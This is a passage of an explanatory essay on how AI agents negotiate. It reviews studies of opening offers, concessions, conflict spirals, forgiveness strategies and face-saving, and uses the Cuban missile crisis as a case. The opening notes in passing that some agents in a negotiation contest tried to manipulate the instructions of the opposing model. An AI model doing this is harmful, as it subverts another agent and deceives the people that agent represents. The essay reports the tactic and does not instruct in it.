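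The overall winner, NegoMate, was instructed to focus on preparation, whereas some other agents tried to manipulate the instructions of the model they were facing. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, NegoMate worked out its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point, and it kept this analysis from the counterpart. An agent that knows its walk-away point can turn down a bad offer politely. Vaccaro and colleagues report that NegoMate reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction.

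It is uncertain how much instructions about tone matter outside this contest. In Anthropic's staff market, telling agents to be friendly or aggressive barely affected results, but the choice of model had a clear effect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Sellers represented by Claude Opus, the stronger of two models, got $2.68 more per item on average, in a market with a median price of $12. Anthropic's later book-trading experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. All agents in the MIT competition ran on the same model, so its results don't allow that comparison.

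### High openings and measured concessions

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a Yale-led team (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measured opening offers and concessions directly. The team had five models from 2025 haggle over 600 secondhand and retail items. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. The researchers told each agent its own limit (the most it could pay or the least it could accept) but not its counterpart's. Unless stated otherwise, the results below cover the 400 items for which some price fell within both sides' limits.

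OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of the remaining distance to its limit in each round. With a limit of $100, it would open at $304, and one average concession would bring it to about $192, slightly below the other sellers' opening prices. Its high opening price left room for concessions that looked generous. It captured 77% of the available gain in its completed sales and reached a deal 95.6% of the time, the highest rate of any seller.

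Among the models acting as buyers, o3 conceded most slowly and again had the highest deal rate, 98%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%. It captured only 24.3% of the gain, compared with o3's 47.2%.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay. That explains Flash's poor prices, but not why it missed so many deals, since a buyer who raises its offer quickly should be easier to satisfy. Impatience is a more likely reason for the missed deals, because Flash's negotiations as a buyer were the shortest and the team attributes many of its failures to walking away. The concession rates come only from completed deals, so they do not describe how Flash behaved in the negotiations that failed. Flash performed respectably as a seller.

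Firmness can still lose deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowest as a seller and had the lowest deal rate in that role, 91.7%. But it captured 72.6% of the gain when it did sell, so it finished well ahead of the three models that gave more away. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games with several players. Statistical agents earned most in those games by making aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected, and a rejected offer does little harm when there is time to make another.

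For the other 200 items, no price could benefit both sides, so the right result was no deal. Sellers still accepted a loss in 5% of these negotiations when o3 was the buyer, and GPT-4.1 accepted one in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. The buyer had no way to punish a refusal, so persistence alone can make an agent give in. Training can make this more likely. When the team trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, the models closed more deals but lost some of the gains they had learned to capture.

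### Understanding the counterpart is not enough

A warm negotiator asks questions and learns what the other side wants, which should help it find good trades. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether models use such knowledge. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some versions, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations per version.

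In their written reasoning, the models identified the counterpart's priorities from the summaries early and accurately, but this did not reliably help the side that had the information. When only the seller was told the buyer's preferences, it often simply gave the buyer what it wanted. The buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had such information.

Suppose the supplier's agent learns that the manufacturer cares most about early delivery, which costs the supplier little. A skilled negotiator would offer early delivery in return for a price of 55. The models in this experiment tended to make the concession without getting enough in return. When Cosentino and colleagues required the agents to name, before each offer, something to give and something to ask for, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

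The final terms followed the first price proposed much more closely than the agents' own valuations. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that models tend to anchor at the extremes of the range regardless of their leverage, so a modest opening is especially risky against another model.

### The price of holding back

Most of the losses in these studies come from asking for little, conceding quickly or giving something for nothing, and restraint requires none of these. The supplier's agent can open at 62, come down slowly and ask for something in return for each concession, without delaying any shipments. If it is also friendly, it may settle for a somewhat worse price than a curt agent would, but it will probably reach agreement more often.

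But these experiments do not measure what the supplier gives up by not withholding the shipment. In the Yale simulations, the worst an agent could do to its counterpart was walk away, which left both with no gain or loss. The MIT role-plays were also ordinary deals, in which neither side could withhold a shipment or file a lawsuit. A threat might earn an agent more than any choice of opening or tone if it works, but leave it worse off than an impasse if it fails.

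Most of the negotiations were also single encounters. Over a long relationship, a satisfied counterpart may be easier to deal with, or it may push harder, as Claude did when GPT-5.2 held back in Payne's games. A friendly reply to an ultimatum could keep the talks going, as warmth did in the MIT competition, or it could convince the manufacturer that the ultimatum is working. That probably depends more on the supplier's next offer than on its tone, because a warm message that still asks for 50 gives the manufacturer little reason to think the supplier is giving in.

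## How should an AI answer a hostile move without feeding a spiral?

Many hostile moves are harder to recognise than the manufacturer's ultimatum. Suppose the two agents are still arguing over the 100 when a shipment the supplier promised for Monday fails to arrive, and by Wednesday the manufacturer is losing money. A truck may have broken down, or the supplier may be holding the goods back to get a better price. The manufacturer's agent may start a fight nobody wanted by punishing an accident, or encourage more pressure by excusing a deliberate delay.

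### How a spiral forms

A conflict spiral is a series of hostile moves in which each provokes the next. It can happen without an aggressor. Each side knows its own reasons but sees only the other's actions, so it tends to regard its own moves as defensive and the other's as aggressive. The manufacturer's agent might stop a payment to protect its principal from a supplier that has stopped delivering. If the supplier's truck really did break down, the supplier would see a customer that has stopped paying for no reason, and might hold back the next shipment to protect itself.

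A small bias is enough to keep a spiral going. Suppose each side overestimates the harm it suffers by a fifth and returns exactly what it thinks it received. A harm of 20 feels like 24, so the victim inflicts 24, which feels like 28.8 to the other side. After five replies the harm has reached almost 50, although both sides believe they have only matched the harm they received. If each side returned four fifths of what it perceived, the harm would slowly shrink instead. An agent that wants its response to be proportionate should therefore do somewhat less harm than it thinks it received.

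Having the means to threaten can also leave both sides worse off. Around 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of players run trucking companies that shared a stretch of one-lane road, and gave some players a gate that could block the other's truck. *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), a popular account of the experiment, reports that when only one player had a gate, that player did better than the other, but both did better than players in pairs where each had a gate. So a player whose opponent had a gate did better without a gate of their own, at least in a game where the two could not talk.

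People who can talk also get into spirals. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,025 text conversations in which volunteers played the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey, the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They could reach a settlement covering a refund, the reviews and apologies, or walk away. About 19% ended without agreement, compared with 3% in a similar collection of negotiations where no one had a grievance. *KODIS* (2025), the paper that describes the dispute conversations, points out that people who walked away gave up a cash bonus over a pretend dispute.

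In one conversation, the buyer asked for a refund on a $75 jersey and the seller offered $50. The buyer mentioned a screenshot of the listing, and the seller replied, "Now you are lying." The buyer threatened to publish the screenshot, the seller threatened to report the buyer for fraud, and the buyer threatened to go to the Attorney General. The seller then walked away.

Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers, whether or not the pair later settled. In the disputes that failed, sellers returned the anger and buyers became angrier still. In those that settled, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also expressed more compassion at the start, and buyers reciprocated. However, Rakshit and colleagues did not tell sellers how to respond, so some sellers may have become angry because their buyers were impossible to satisfy. An AI seller that stayed calm in a random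 half of its disputes would better test whether staying calm helps.

Accusing someone of lying attacks their face, meaning their standing with their own side, their opponent and onlookers. In *Sticks and Stones* (2007), Jeanne Brett, Mara Olekalns and colleagues studied such language in real disputes between eBay users. Disputes were less likely to settle when people expressed negative emotions or gave each other orders, and more likely when they explained what had caused the problem.

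### When threats help and when they make things worse

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts go wrong. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but a threat frightens the other side into arming itself, which looks like a threat in return. The standard example is the approach of the First World War, and the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, one side wants to gain at the other's expense and looks for weakness. Concessions convince it that it can safely demand more, so the remedy is firmness. The standard example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

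The two models imply opposite responses to the same hostile move. Jervis argued that people who disagree about policy usually disagree about what the opponent wants, rather than about how threats work in general. An agent with one fixed temperament will therefore do well against some opponents and badly against others. In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2's restraint did it no harm against a copy of itself but was disastrous against Claude.

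The late shipment could fit either model. Suppose that if the manufacturer's agent retaliates against an innocent supplier, the talks collapse and the manufacturer gets 35 from arbitration instead of 50 from an even split, a loss of 15. If the agent lets deliberate pressure pass, the supplier stops one more shipment, which costs the manufacturer 20. Assume the manufacturer loses nothing when the agent retaliates against deliberate pressure or lets an innocent delay pass. If *p* is the chance that the delay was deliberate, the expected cost is 15(1 − *p*) for retaliating and 20*p* for letting it pass. Retaliation is better only when *p* is above 15/35, or about 43%.

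With these illustrative numbers, when *p* is one half, the average loss is 7.5 from retaliating and 10 from letting the delay pass. An agent that learned the truth first could avoid both losses, so a reliable answer would be worth up to 7.5 to its principal. That is a good reason to wait a day before responding, unless waiting would itself cause a very large loss.

### Interests, rights and power

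Dispute researchers often sort what people say into appeals to interests, rights and power. An appeal to interests concerns what the sides need. For example, the manufacturer's agent might ask which parts the supplier could send first. An appeal to rights invokes a rule or a standard of fairness, such as the delivery date in the contract. An appeal to power threatens or inflicts harm to force a concession. William Ury, Brett and Stephen Goldberg, who developed the framework, recommend trying interests first, then rights, and power last. Beyond Intractability's *Reprise* explains that this order tends to cost less and preserve relationships better.

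Lytle, Brett and Shapiro (1999), in *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes*, accept that focusing on interests sometimes fails. But they warn that arguing about rights tends to produce a winner and a loser, or a compromise that misses gains both sides could have had. If the manufacturer needs only a tenth of the late parts urgently, a debate about the delivery clause will not reveal that. Negotiators move back and forth among interests, rights and power, and they often answer an appeal to rights or power in kind.

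*Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation* (Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, 1998) is the main study of how to stop a spiral. It found that the more often negotiators returned each other's contentious messages, the more one-sided their results were. One party may therefore do very well out of a spiral, but an agent that joins one risks a bad result for its principal, since it seldom knows in advance which party will benefit.

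Brett and colleagues also tested three ways to break a spiral and found that each could work. A negotiator can decline to return the hostility and talk about interests instead. It can combine a contentious reply with a conciliatory one. It can also name what is happening, for example by saying that the two sides are now trading threats instead of discussing delivery. *How to Deal with Threats*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports that naming the pattern is the most effective of the three.

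An agent responding to a hostile move has to be careful to describe the conversation rather than guess at the counterpart's motives. If it says "We are both making threats", the counterpart can agree without admitting fault. If it says "You are bluffing" and is wrong, it has insulted someone who was telling the truth, such as a supplier whose truck really did break down.

The article advises working out what lies behind a threat before answering it. Some people threaten because they feel mistreated and want someone to listen, and an agent can acknowledge their complaint without conceding anything. Others are describing a real constraint or a good alternative to a deal, and the rest are bluffing. In the article's example, a contractor threatens to sue a supplier over a changed delivery date. The supplier should ask why a lawsuit would be better for the contractor than more talks. If the contractor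 expects to win in court, the threat reflects its breakdown value, meaning what it expects to get if talks fail. If the delay could bankrupt the contractor, the supplier has learned that a solution must keep the contractor solvent.

If an opponent responds only to force, the article recommends a counterthreat followed immediately by a return to interests. The sample reply tells the contractor that recent rulings favour the supplier and that both sides would save money by avoiding a trial. This counterthreat is mild because it corrects the contractor's estimate of what would happen if talks broke down and adds no new harm, much like the restrained supplier's statement that it was prepared for arbitration. An agent can therefore disclose its alternatives and still show restraint. The article also cites research by Brett, Olekalns and Laurie Weingart showing that solutions based on interests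 often come only after both sides have shown their power.

An agent that makes a threat has little reason to sound angry. Krakovsky (2012) reports research by Margaret Neale, Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues in which a simple threat won more concessions than anger. Rakshit and colleagues add that anger can encourage compromise in negotiations over a new deal but tends to provoke retaliation in a dispute, where each side already has a grievance. Results about anger in ordinary haggling are therefore a poor guide to the late shipment.

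### How models answer hostility in a dispute

In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) put language models into the jersey dispute. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced, played both sides in 1,000 conversations. The researchers compared these with 248 conversations between people. They counted appeals to rights and power as competitive and everything else as non-competitive. A model escalated when it answered a non-competitive message with a competitive one, and de-escalated when it answered a competitive message with a non-competitive one.

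GPT-4o mini escalated more readily than the other models, and Claude strongly favoured de-escalation. People escalated in some situations and de-escalated in others. They began by establishing the facts and moved on to proposals and concessions later, whereas the models tended to start with proposals and conceded earlier and more persistently.

A high de-escalation rate may not serve the principal, because the measure counts a concession as a non-competitive reply. An agent that gave in to every threat would get a perfect score, while one that politely quoted the delivery clause in response to the late shipment would count as escalating, since that is an appeal to rights. A better measure would separate changes in tone and harm from changes in the demand.

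In the same experiment, the researchers gave each model a personality, and more agreeable versions of all three models earned lower scores. Agreeableness also reduced escalation in GPT-4o mini and Claude. People's scores showed no such link with their personalities. Part of the models' loss may be an artefact, because the researchers made the apology count for more in the scores of agreeable models. Even so, "be agreeable" looks like a poor instruction for an agent that should stay calm and hold its price.

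### How much can an agent forgive?

If the manufacturer's agent cannot find out why the shipment was late, it has to decide how often to excuse hostile moves that may have been accidents. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting always earns more, but over many rounds, a player can respond to how the other has behaved.

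Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for this game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it rewards cooperation, punishes defection at once and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does.

Tit-for-tat's weakness is that it cannot recover from accidents. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. Then A defects and B cooperates, and they keep alternating until another mistake occurs. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting. A mistake in either of these states starts the alternation again.

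If mistakes are rare and all equally likely, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player cooperates in half of all rounds. Alternating players average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points, so the overall average is ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points per round, compared with 3 if neither ever made a mistake. Rarer mistakes delay the damage but do not change this long-run average.

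A player can escape a spiral of retaliation by sometimes forgiving. After a defection, it cooperates with probability *q* and otherwise defects in return. If both players do this, a mistaken defection leads on average to (1 − *q*)/*q* retaliations before one of them forgives. That is nine retaliations if they forgive 10% of the time, and just over two if they forgive 30%.

However, a counterpart can exploit too much forgiveness. If it always defects, it gets 5 points when the agent forgives and 1 when the agent does not, which averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Steady cooperation would give it 3 points, so constant defection is worse for it only if 1 + 4*q* < 3, or *q* < 1/2.

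The limit for a single defection is stricter. A counterpart that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the counterpart gets 0 instead of 3. Its expected loss is 3(1 − *q*), which must be more than 2 to deter the defection, so *q* must be below 1/3. An agent that forgives 40% of defections would deter a counterpart from always defecting but not from cheating now and then.

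Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made this strategy famous as generous tit-for-tat in a 1992 paper in *Nature*. Their version forgives about a third of defections under these payoffs. They simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Strict tit-for-tat was good at driving out constant defectors, but a more generous version then replaced it.

The limit of one third assumes that the relationship will almost certainly continue. If another round follows with probability *w*, the counterpart can face retaliation only if that round happens, so the condition becomes 3*w*(1 − *q*) > 2, or *q* < 1 − 2/(3*w*).

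| Chance that the game ends after each round | Forgiveness must stay below |
|---|---|
| Almost zero | 33% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 33% or more | No forgiveness is safe |

An agent can be more generous to a supplier it expects to deal with for years than to one whose contract is about to expire. If the chance that the relationship ends after any given round is above one half, even permanent retaliation after the first defection is not enough to make cooperating better than defecting.

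### Language models in the repeated game

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments of this game with the same payoffs. In most of them, each of 24 players, including tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat, played all the others. The tournaments ran in five phases. Strategies that scored above average gained places in the next phase, and weak ones lost theirs. The models were told the chance that a match would end after each round. These models are now old, so the results are more useful as examples of how strategies fail than as a guide to current products.

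When that chance was 10%, cooperative play did well. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87.6% of its moves and went from two places to three. When the chance was 75%, it cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase. Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat disappeared too. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places. No threat of retaliation could have made cooperation worthwhile in such short matches, so GPT-4o mini's mistake was cooperating at all, rather than being too forgiving.

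In another tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a player that moved at random back into the population in every phase. Generous tit-for-tat, which in their version forgave 10% of defections, grew from two places to four, while strict tit-for-tat stayed at two. This fits the theory that forgiveness helps when some defections are random. But they ran each tournament only once, so the two-place difference could be luck.

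The last tournament had 20 places. Three models played one another, as well as a random player and a statistical program that tried to identify its opponent's strategy. When a model had cooperated and its opponent had defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. Claude and GPT-4o mini both exceeded the one-third limit, but that limit applies to a player who responds only to the opponent's last move. These two models cooperated less often when both players had just defected, Claude 39.7% of the time and GPT-4o mini 16.3%.

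If those rates held against an opponent that always defected, Claude would end up cooperating in about half of all rounds. The opponent would average about 3.06 points, slightly more than the 3 it could get from steady cooperation. Against GPT-4o mini it would average only about 1.9. On this measure Claude was the easier model to exploit, yet it finished with five places and GPT-4o mini with three. An agent can look successful in a test because no opponent there has found its weakness.

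### Answering the late shipment

The most useful thing the manufacturer's agent can do is ask what happened, an option the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Random forgiveness is a way to cope with not knowing whether a defection was an accident. An agent that can find out should excuse accidents and respond to deliberate defections.

A supplier that is withholding goods has a reason to blame the carrier, so the agent should ask for evidence it can check, such as the carrier's record. While it waits, it can limit its principal's losses. It might write: "Monday's shipment has not arrived. Has it left your warehouse, and can you send us the carrier's record? We are holding the payment for that shipment and will release it the day the goods arrive. All other orders and payments continue, and our offer of an even split still stands."

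The agent accuses nobody in its message, so the supplier can answer without defending its honesty. The response affects one payment and should cost the supplier less than the 20 the manufacturer stands to lose. The supplier also knows exactly how to end it. If the record shows a breakdown, the goods arrive, the agent pays, and neither side has anything to take back.

If the supplier offers an excuse but no record, the agent should not have a fixed rule of excusing the first such delay, because every supplier the firm deals with can learn that it can be late once without consequence. Forgiving at random, below the limit, prevents this, but the firm would then treat identical suppliers differently for no reason it could explain to them. It is fairer to excuse delays based on evidence and to tell suppliers so in advance.

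Suppose instead that the supplier admits it is holding the goods until it gets 60. The agent can point out that the two sides have moved from discussing the price to stopping deliveries and payments, ask why the supplier needs the extra 10, and maintain its offer while still withholding payment. It doesn't need to punish the supplier further, because holding the goods already costs the supplier as much as it would gain from the extra 10.

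Unlike a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, who gains immediately, the supplier profits only if the manufacturer's agent gives up more than 10 to get the goods moving. The agent can therefore be generous about the delay, as long as it makes no concession to end it. But if the supplier has sold the missing goods to another customer at a higher price, it has gained from the delay whatever the agent says about the 100, and the limits on forgiveness apply again.

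## How can an AI let its opponent back down without humiliation?

A supplier that has told a trade newspaper it will accept nothing under 60 may refuse 50, even though arbitration would bring it only 35. If it takes 50, its other customers may conclude that its refusals aren't firm and press for discounts of their own. If those discounts would cost it 20, the offer of 50 is worth only 30 to the supplier, less than it would get from arbitration. An arbitrator's award of 50 would not do this damage, because the supplier never agreed to the figure. The public demand has therefore narrowed the bargaining range from 35–65 to 55–65.

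The 20 represents the harm from losing face, and each audience that sees a party back down can add to that harm in a different way. A sales director at the supplier who promised the board 60 may lose authority or a job. The manufacturer may expect the supplier to back down again next year, and future counterparts may learn of the concession from the trade press. *The role of face in the decision not to negotiate* (2010) proposes that a threat to face can even keep people from starting negotiations that would earn them money.

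The manufacturer's agent can make it easier for the supplier to back down by offering more money or by making the same amount less embarrassing to accept. The second option often costs less.

### People who paid to avoid looking weak

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Bert Brown, participants bargained with someone who was secretly following a script and systematically exploited them. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and others that they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate, and did so more severely, even though retaliating reduced their own earnings. This account comes from *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (Johnson, 1971), which tested how wanting to save face affects replies to a threat.

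In Johnson's experiment, 20 male students each moved across a map toward one of three goals worth 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points, which they could exchange for money. After each student's first step toward the richest goal, his opponent, who worked for Johnson, sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. If the opponent meant it, the richest goal was now worthless, but the student could still earn 1,000 points by going to the second goal. A third person plotted the moves on a wall map. This onlooker was a man for half the students and an attractive woman for the other half. Johnson expected the students to care more about looking strong in front of the woman.

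| Response to the threat | Little face at stake | Much face at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Complied at once | 9 | 2 |
| Complied later | 1 | 4 |
| Never complied | 0 | 4 |

The men with more face at stake thought the fine mattered less and were less likely to attribute the opponent's behaviour to greed. Johnson infers that they had come to see the threat as a personal attack rather than a move in a game about money. He recommends delivering threats in private, because an audience may make a threat more credible but also makes it harder to obey. The sample is tiny and the choice of onlooker is a crude way to vary how much face was at stake, but the difference is large.

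### What Khrushchev could claim in October 1962

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. All the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured an air strike followed by an invasion, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a history by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. President Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade legally assumed a state of war, and the word helped him win the support of the Organization of American States.

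The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called it a blockade anyway and announced that his ships would proceed. Some turned back, and the US navy stopped others, found no offensive weapons and let them through. An air strike would probably have killed Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev would have had to explain why he did not hit back. Turning his ships around gave him no deaths to answer for. He could also present the caution at sea as mutual. His *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* (Khrushchev, 1962) welcomed Kennedy's reply to U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, about keeping their vessels apart, and called it a "reasonable step".

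Khrushchev had sent two letters with different terms. On 26 October he proposed to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he added that the Americans must remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba. Kennedy answered the first letter. His reply, which the JFK Library has published, lists the terms as "the key elements of your proposals" and calls them generally acceptable. Khrushchev could therefore tell his own side that the Americans had accepted a Soviet plan.

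Kennedy's public pledge not to invade Cuba gave Khrushchev a reason to withdraw the missiles. In his answer of 28 October, which the Center for History Education reproduces, Khrushchev wrote that he had supplied the weapons "to prevent an attack on Cuba" and that he trusted Kennedy's statement that there would be none. By that account, the missiles had served their purpose and could be removed. The claim was open to challenge, since Kennedy had made his assurance conditional on United Nations arrangements to supervise the removal.

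Kennedy dealt with the Turkish missiles in secret. On the evening of 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Robert Kennedy warned that the military wanted to "respond to fire with fire" and indicated that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey soon, but not as part of any public settlement. The historian Sheldon Stern, writing for the History News Network, calls it a myth that Kennedy accepted Khrushchev's first letter and ignored the second. The private assurance about the missiles supports his view, because it gave Khrushchev most of what the second letter had asked for.

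This concession let Khrushchev tell his colleagues, but not the world, that he had traded missiles for missiles. The public saw only a Soviet withdrawal, so the secrecy protected Kennedy's face more than Khrushchev's. Khrushchev accepted the secrecy. In a private letter of 28 October, quoted in The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he told Kennedy that he understood "the delicacy involved for you" in discussing the matter openly. He later called the promise "symbolic", in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, because the American missiles were already obsolete.

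Kennedy kept up the pressure while he offered the Soviets a way to back down. He kept the quarantine in place until 20 November, by which time they had also agreed to remove their bombers from Cuba. The US removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey the following April.

### What the secret cost

The two sides disagreed almost at once about what they had agreed. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy an unsigned letter from Khrushchev about Kennedy's conversation with Dobrynin. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy wrote that the letter "did not properly set forth" what he had said. Dobrynin (1962) reported in his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A. F. Dobrynin* that Kennedy confirmed an understanding on the Turkish bases the next day, but insisted that nobody mention any connection with Cuba. An understanding that neither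 side may write down is easy to deny, and the Soviets had to rely on Kennedy's interest in keeping it.

The arrangement had drawbacks for other people. The Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how Washington had to win over the governments of Italy and Turkey without telling them about the trade. Kennedy told former president Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal", and The Nation reports that Kennedy's aides kept silent for more than 25 years. Dobrynin disclosed the details of the meeting in 1989.

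In the meantime, observers drew the wrong lesson. Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The Lie That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy* that Americans came to believe Kennedy had won "without giving an inch". In an interview with Bernard Gwertzman, *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he adds that this belief made it harder for later presidents to do what common sense required. A United States Institute of Peace paper recounts the historian Eliot Cohen's argument that overconfidence after the crisis helped lead Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers into Vietnam. That war had many causes, and no one can measure how much a mistaken story contributed to it. But a president who believes Kennedy won by toughness alone has less reason to look for a trade.

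The same story could mislead a language model. Panda and Reddie worry that models learn from public writing about threats and resolve. Much of what people wrote before 1989 about this crisis leaves out the concession that helped end it.

An AI negotiator can prevent the most serious misunderstandings by keeping a full record for its principal, even when the two sides agree to tell the public less. If a manufacturer's managers read only that a supplier "dropped its demand", they may tell the agent to offer nothing next time.

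### What a government can tell its public

In *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) tested which explanations make a retreat easier to defend at home. Their 2015 survey experiment gave people in China a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the harm conflict would do to the country's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. Pressure on a government to back down may therefore make a retreat harder to defend at home.

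Their result fits a more recent survey of 2,506 adults in mainland China, described in The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). The survey researchers concluded that the public was "ready to deal but not back down" in the trade conflict with the United States and wanted Washington to treat Beijing as an equal.

An opponent can supply the explanation too. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, asked Americans about a president who promised to push back an invader and then did nothing while the invader conquered its neighbour. Some respondents also read a statement by the invader or an outsider. When the invader promised to cooperate on regional stability after the war, the odds of a higher approval rating for the president rose by about 63%. They roughly doubled when the invader said that the war concerned only the two countries fighting it. A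 warning from the UN secretary-general that it would be inappropriate to intervene alone raised them by 73%. Each statement clearly helped, but with 1,531 respondents divided among six groups, the differences between the statements are too small to rank them reliably.

A threat by the invader to make intervention very damaging also raised approval, by 59%, which seems to contradict the Chinese result. Differences between the scenarios could explain this. The Americans were judging a distant war in which their country had no territory at stake, whereas the Chinese respondents were judging their own country's dispute with an old rival, and a third country was making the threat. People can take a threat as an excuse for backing down ("it would have done us too much harm") or as an insult, and an agent will seldom know beforehand which way they will take it.

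An explanation that protects a leader at home may not work on other audiences. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Quek, Kohama and Tago, 2024) reports experiments in Japan about the country's real dispute with China. Explanations that reduced the political damage to a leader at home also made the leader's own public think the country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally didn't reduce the damage in the eyes of the other country. For the supplier, this suggests that a good explanation may satisfy the board without impressing the manufacturer.

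### The tools and where they fail

Each of the following gives the supplier something to say other than "we gave in".

| Tool | What the supplier can say | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal steps | "Both of us moved." | One side moves first and the other returns too little |
| Neutral wording | "We have revised the schedule." | The other side announces a victory |
| An outside principle or mediator | "We accepted the industry index." | The principle plainly favours one side, or both sides wait for the mediator |
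| A private channel | Nothing, which is the point | Someone leaks, or the audience that needs persuading never hears of the concession |
| A concession on a different issue | "We won a longer contract." | The new issue is worthless, or a third party bears the cost |
| Time | "Circumstances have changed." | The harm grows during the delay, or one side uses it to get stronger |

Reciprocal steps need not be equal. *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung, 2026) distinguishes matching the other side's step from returning visibly less or visibly more. An agent that returns slightly more may make the next step easier for its opponent, but its own principal then has to defend the difference. The first step is the hardest, since either side's supporters may call it surrender. *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war*, by He, suggested that Beijing publicly invite the Americans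 to talks, or that Malaysia host a meeting at a regional summit, so that neither government would have to be seen asking for talks.

Neutral wording works only if the side that did better refrains from claiming a win. Koo and Quek (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, found that the Chinese government could lower the public cost of de-escalating by describing the outcome as a win. But the United States could undo that effect by doing the same, even if it was the one backing down. The manufacturer's agent should therefore let the supplier announce its success and not announce its own.

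Mediators help because a party can concede to them instead of to its opponent. *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970) found that when a mediator suggested the midpoint between two negotiators, both made substantial concessions and felt less weak for making them. But *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) found that bargainers with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Perhaps people who expect a mediator save their concessions for the mediator's proposal. An unannounced suggestion when talks are stuck would avoid that problem, but the supplier and the manufacturer both already know that an arbitrator is waiting.

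Waiting can calm an audience, but during the Cuban missile crisis it also brought the missile sites closer to readiness. On 26 October, Kennedy gave diplomacy a little longer, even though he thought only an attack would remove the missiles and waiting was becoming more dangerous.

### When the counterpart is an AI

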